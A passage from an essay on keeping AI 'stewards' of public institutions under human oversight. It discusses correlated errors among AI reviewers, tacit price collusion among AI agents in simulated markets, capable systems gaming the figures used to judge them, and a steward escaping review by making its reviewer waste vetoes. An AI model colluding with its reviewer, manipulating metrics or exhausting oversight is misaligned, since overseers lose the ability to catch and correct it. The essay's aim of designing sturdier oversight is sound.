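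More capable models shared more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival companies, choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 cases from a safety dataset, accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. With a correlation of 0.56, two checkers that each miss 10% of violations would both miss the same 6%. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause, though adjusting for the difficulty of the cases hardly changed the result for the first 400.

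Buying from a different company made little difference there. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Gorbett and colleagues found a somewhat larger benefit among 15 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to identify which claims it treated as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models treated as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

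The formula explains why so little changed. At a miss rate of 10%, lowering the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces the share of violations that both checkers miss from 3.7% to 2.8%. Halving each checker's miss rate while keeping the correlation at 0.3 reduces that share to 1.7%. Parliament would usually gain more from a more accurate reviewer than from one that is different but no more accurate.

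A much weaker model may be an exception. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.07 between the leading models and small open-weight ones. The small models were right about 66% of the time. On those figures, two leading models would both be wrong in roughly 4.8% of cases, and a leading model paired with a small one in 3.6%. However, the small model would object in about 30% of cases where the leading one was right. It would be a poor choice to hold a veto, but its objections could help people choose which cases to examine.

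Using a different kind of AI as a reviewer might come closer to using a reviewer from a different profession. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested this by comparing language models with two commercial "decision models", which grade work against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and their errors were correlated with the other's on six of seven tests that used graded scales. Two decision models are too few to rule out the idea, and some of the shared errors may reflect unclear criteria or disagreement among the human graders. But the results don't support the idea that a different kind of AI would catch errors that a language model misses.

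An auditor can detect some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge opposite claims separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. An auditor could do the same with "this tariff is within the mandate" and "this tariff exceeds the mandate". After correcting for a tendency to say yes, the method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It cannot detect the error when two stewards both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as correct answers would be.

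All these experiments used short questions with an answer key. Whether a tariff serves a mandate is a longer and vaguer question, and AI stewards' errors on it could be more or less alike than the errors in the experiments.

### Collusion without an agreement

Checkers can also fail because they accommodate each other. Economists call it tacit collusion when competing firms keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Each firm expects its rivals to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own, so none cuts. A steward and its reviewer could collude in a similar way if the reviewer approved nearly everything and the steward avoided acts that would embarrass the reviewer.

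In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four AI sellers in a simulated market for 200 rounds. The sellers could not communicate. Lee instructed them to maximise long-run profit but did not mention cooperation. Lee used the cheapest models from four companies, with minimal reasoning, and ran each combination 20 times. In the table, 0% is the profit of competing firms and 100% is what they would earn as a single monopolist.

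| Sellers | Average share of the monopoly gain | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers did badly because they mostly drifted to prices higher than a monopolist would charge. Mixing models from different companies did not reliably reduce collusion. Gemini and Claude together earned more than either did alone, and only the market with all four models was clearly less collusive than the single-model markets. These rankings will probably not last, since they depend on one prompt, one kind of market and models that companies replace every few months.

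Other differences matter more than the brand. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two patient sellers running the open model DeepSeek-R1 raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when a patient seller was paired with a short-sighted one, and to 7% when one seller had less information about its rival's past prices. Pairing a large model with a smaller one left the increase at 21%, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. These results are encouraging for separate legal loyalties, since the two changes that weakened collusion most gave the sellers different goals or different information.

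The outcome also depends on what the agents can see. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that AI sellers could keep prices high in markets where every buyer chooses the cheapest seller, if they set a price every round and saw their rivals' full price history. Sellers moved towards competition when they worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only periodically. A designer might therefore let a reviewing steward see the act under review but not how the other steward reacted to its earlier rulings. But the reviewer would then struggle to notice a mandate expanding through many small decisions, so people would have to watch for that.

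The evidence conflicts on whether telling AI agents not to collude is enough to stop them. Keppo and colleagues found that such an instruction worked on GPT-5-mini. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, also from 2026, in which prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it but outside enforcement did. Until someone explains the difference, relying on the instruction alone would be risky.

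Pricing experiments are imperfect evidence about stewards, because sellers profit directly from collusion while a reviewer earns nothing by approving a tariff. But the reviewer's developer has an incentive to make it lenient if the developer hopes to keep its contract and parliament prefers to avoid disputes. Paying the developer a fixed fee and testing the reviewer on planted violations would weaken that incentive.

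### When people cannot follow the stewards

Parliament can plant a violation only if someone can recognize one. Rost examines what happens when people no longer can, using central banks as an example of oversight that works. A central bank publishes its reasoning and explains itself to legislators, and its leaders may be replaced if it performs badly. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. For example, if the published minutes are vague, legislators with economists on their staff can still ask why inflation is above target.

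All three checks depend on somebody being able to assess the bank's work. If an AI system's abilities far exceed those of its overseers, the overseers cannot evaluate its published reasoning or test its answers to their questions, and they have no sound basis for penalising it. The checks then fail together. In terms of the formula, Rost is describing a correlation close to 1 between the human checks themselves. The German judges in 2020 did not have this problem, because they could see without being economists that the ECB's decisions contained no weighing of side effects.

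Rost distinguishes opacity, which better tools for inspecting AI systems might fix, from incomprehensibility, where people could see every step of the reasoning and still not follow it. The argument is partly true by definition, because Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough. The claim that the checks fail at the same time is the useful part, because a government might otherwise respond to one failing check by relying on another.

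People could still judge a steward by results, because anyone can count the hours without electricity. Rost objects that a capable system can influence the figures people use to judge it, and that nobody can be sure what another policy would have achieved. An electricity steward could report excellent figures for ten years by postponing repairs. Counting outages would be much better at revealing mistakes that show up within months than those that take a decade.

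Rost analyses only a single system, but suggests that any workable proposal would need several that check one another, and does not examine whether they could. One possible reply is that a steward could explain another's errors to people, since confirming an error can be far easier than finding it. In the electricity example, engineers might never have thought of extending the old discount to more factories, but once somebody suggests it they can calculate whether it cuts shortages to 2.5 hours. Geoffrey Irving and two co-authors proposed a version of this in 2018 called "debate", in which two AI systems argue before a human judge.

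This reply fails if the stewards make the same error. At the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, a second steward would also miss 60% of the violations that the first one missed. People would hear no argument about those violations and would probably take the silence as reassurance.

The reply also fails if the stewards disagree about something people cannot judge. Suppose one forecasts that a new tariff will destabilise the grid in eight years, the other denies it, and each supplies a thousand pages that no engineer can fault. People would then know that something may be wrong, so the grid company could hold back any step it could not reverse. But people still could not tell which steward is right, and might side with the one that explains itself better. If such warnings come every week, people will start to ignore them.

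So the reply works only where the stewards disagree and a person can check the decisive step. Designers can make such cases more common by letting the reviewer veto an act only if its objection includes a test that people can carry out, such as a calculation or a prediction for the next six months. Any other objection would count as a warning. This rule would let some real violations through, but it would keep the final judgement with people who understood what they were deciding.

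### Deadlock

Europe's dispute ended because the people running the institutions involved chose restraint. None of them wanted to be responsible for damaging the euro, and they had months or years to look for a resolution. An AI steward has no career to protect, and may make thousands of decisions in the time a court takes to hear one case.

Suppose each of two stewards refuses to back down in 20% of their disputes. If their refusals are independent, both refuse in 4% of disputes. If the refusals have a correlation of 0.56, both refuse in about 13%. Nobody has measured whether refusals are correlated in the way errors are, but similar training could make two stewards most confident in the same kinds of case, even when they reach opposite conclusions.

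The closest evidence on deadlock comes from Lee's markets. Prices settled in 102 of 120 runs without a GPT seller, but in only 11 of 100 runs with one or more. The GPT sellers kept making small price changes and the other sellers responded to each one, so prices kept moving. Stewards could deadlock in the same way if the electricity steward changed its tariff slightly after every objection and the reviewer treated each change as a new case, leaving the grid company without a final tariff.

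Developers could train stewards to give way more readily, but Lee's results suggest that such stewards would avoid deadlock mainly by failing to object. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their prices in response to a rival's lower price only about a fifth of the time. This restraint helped prices settle, but it also kept them high. Restraint similarly ended the PSPP dispute, but it also meant that no independent body examined whether the ECB's assessment was sound.

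Imposing restraint through rules is safer. The rules could give the stewards two rounds to resolve a dispute. If they failed, the old tariff would stay in force, or an emergency order would stand. The rules could also limit the reviewer to, say, 50 vetoes a year, so that it saved them for serious cases. A steward trying to escape review could provoke the reviewer into wasting its vetoes on trivial acts, so parliament would need the power to grant more.

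The remaining disputes would go to a panel of people. With 40 deadlocks a year, the panel could hear slightly less than one a week, but with 130 it would have to rush or settle most of them by the default rule. Some disputes would still be too hard for its members to judge. They could then choose the option that is easier to undo, which engineers can often identify even when they cannot follow either steward's forecast.
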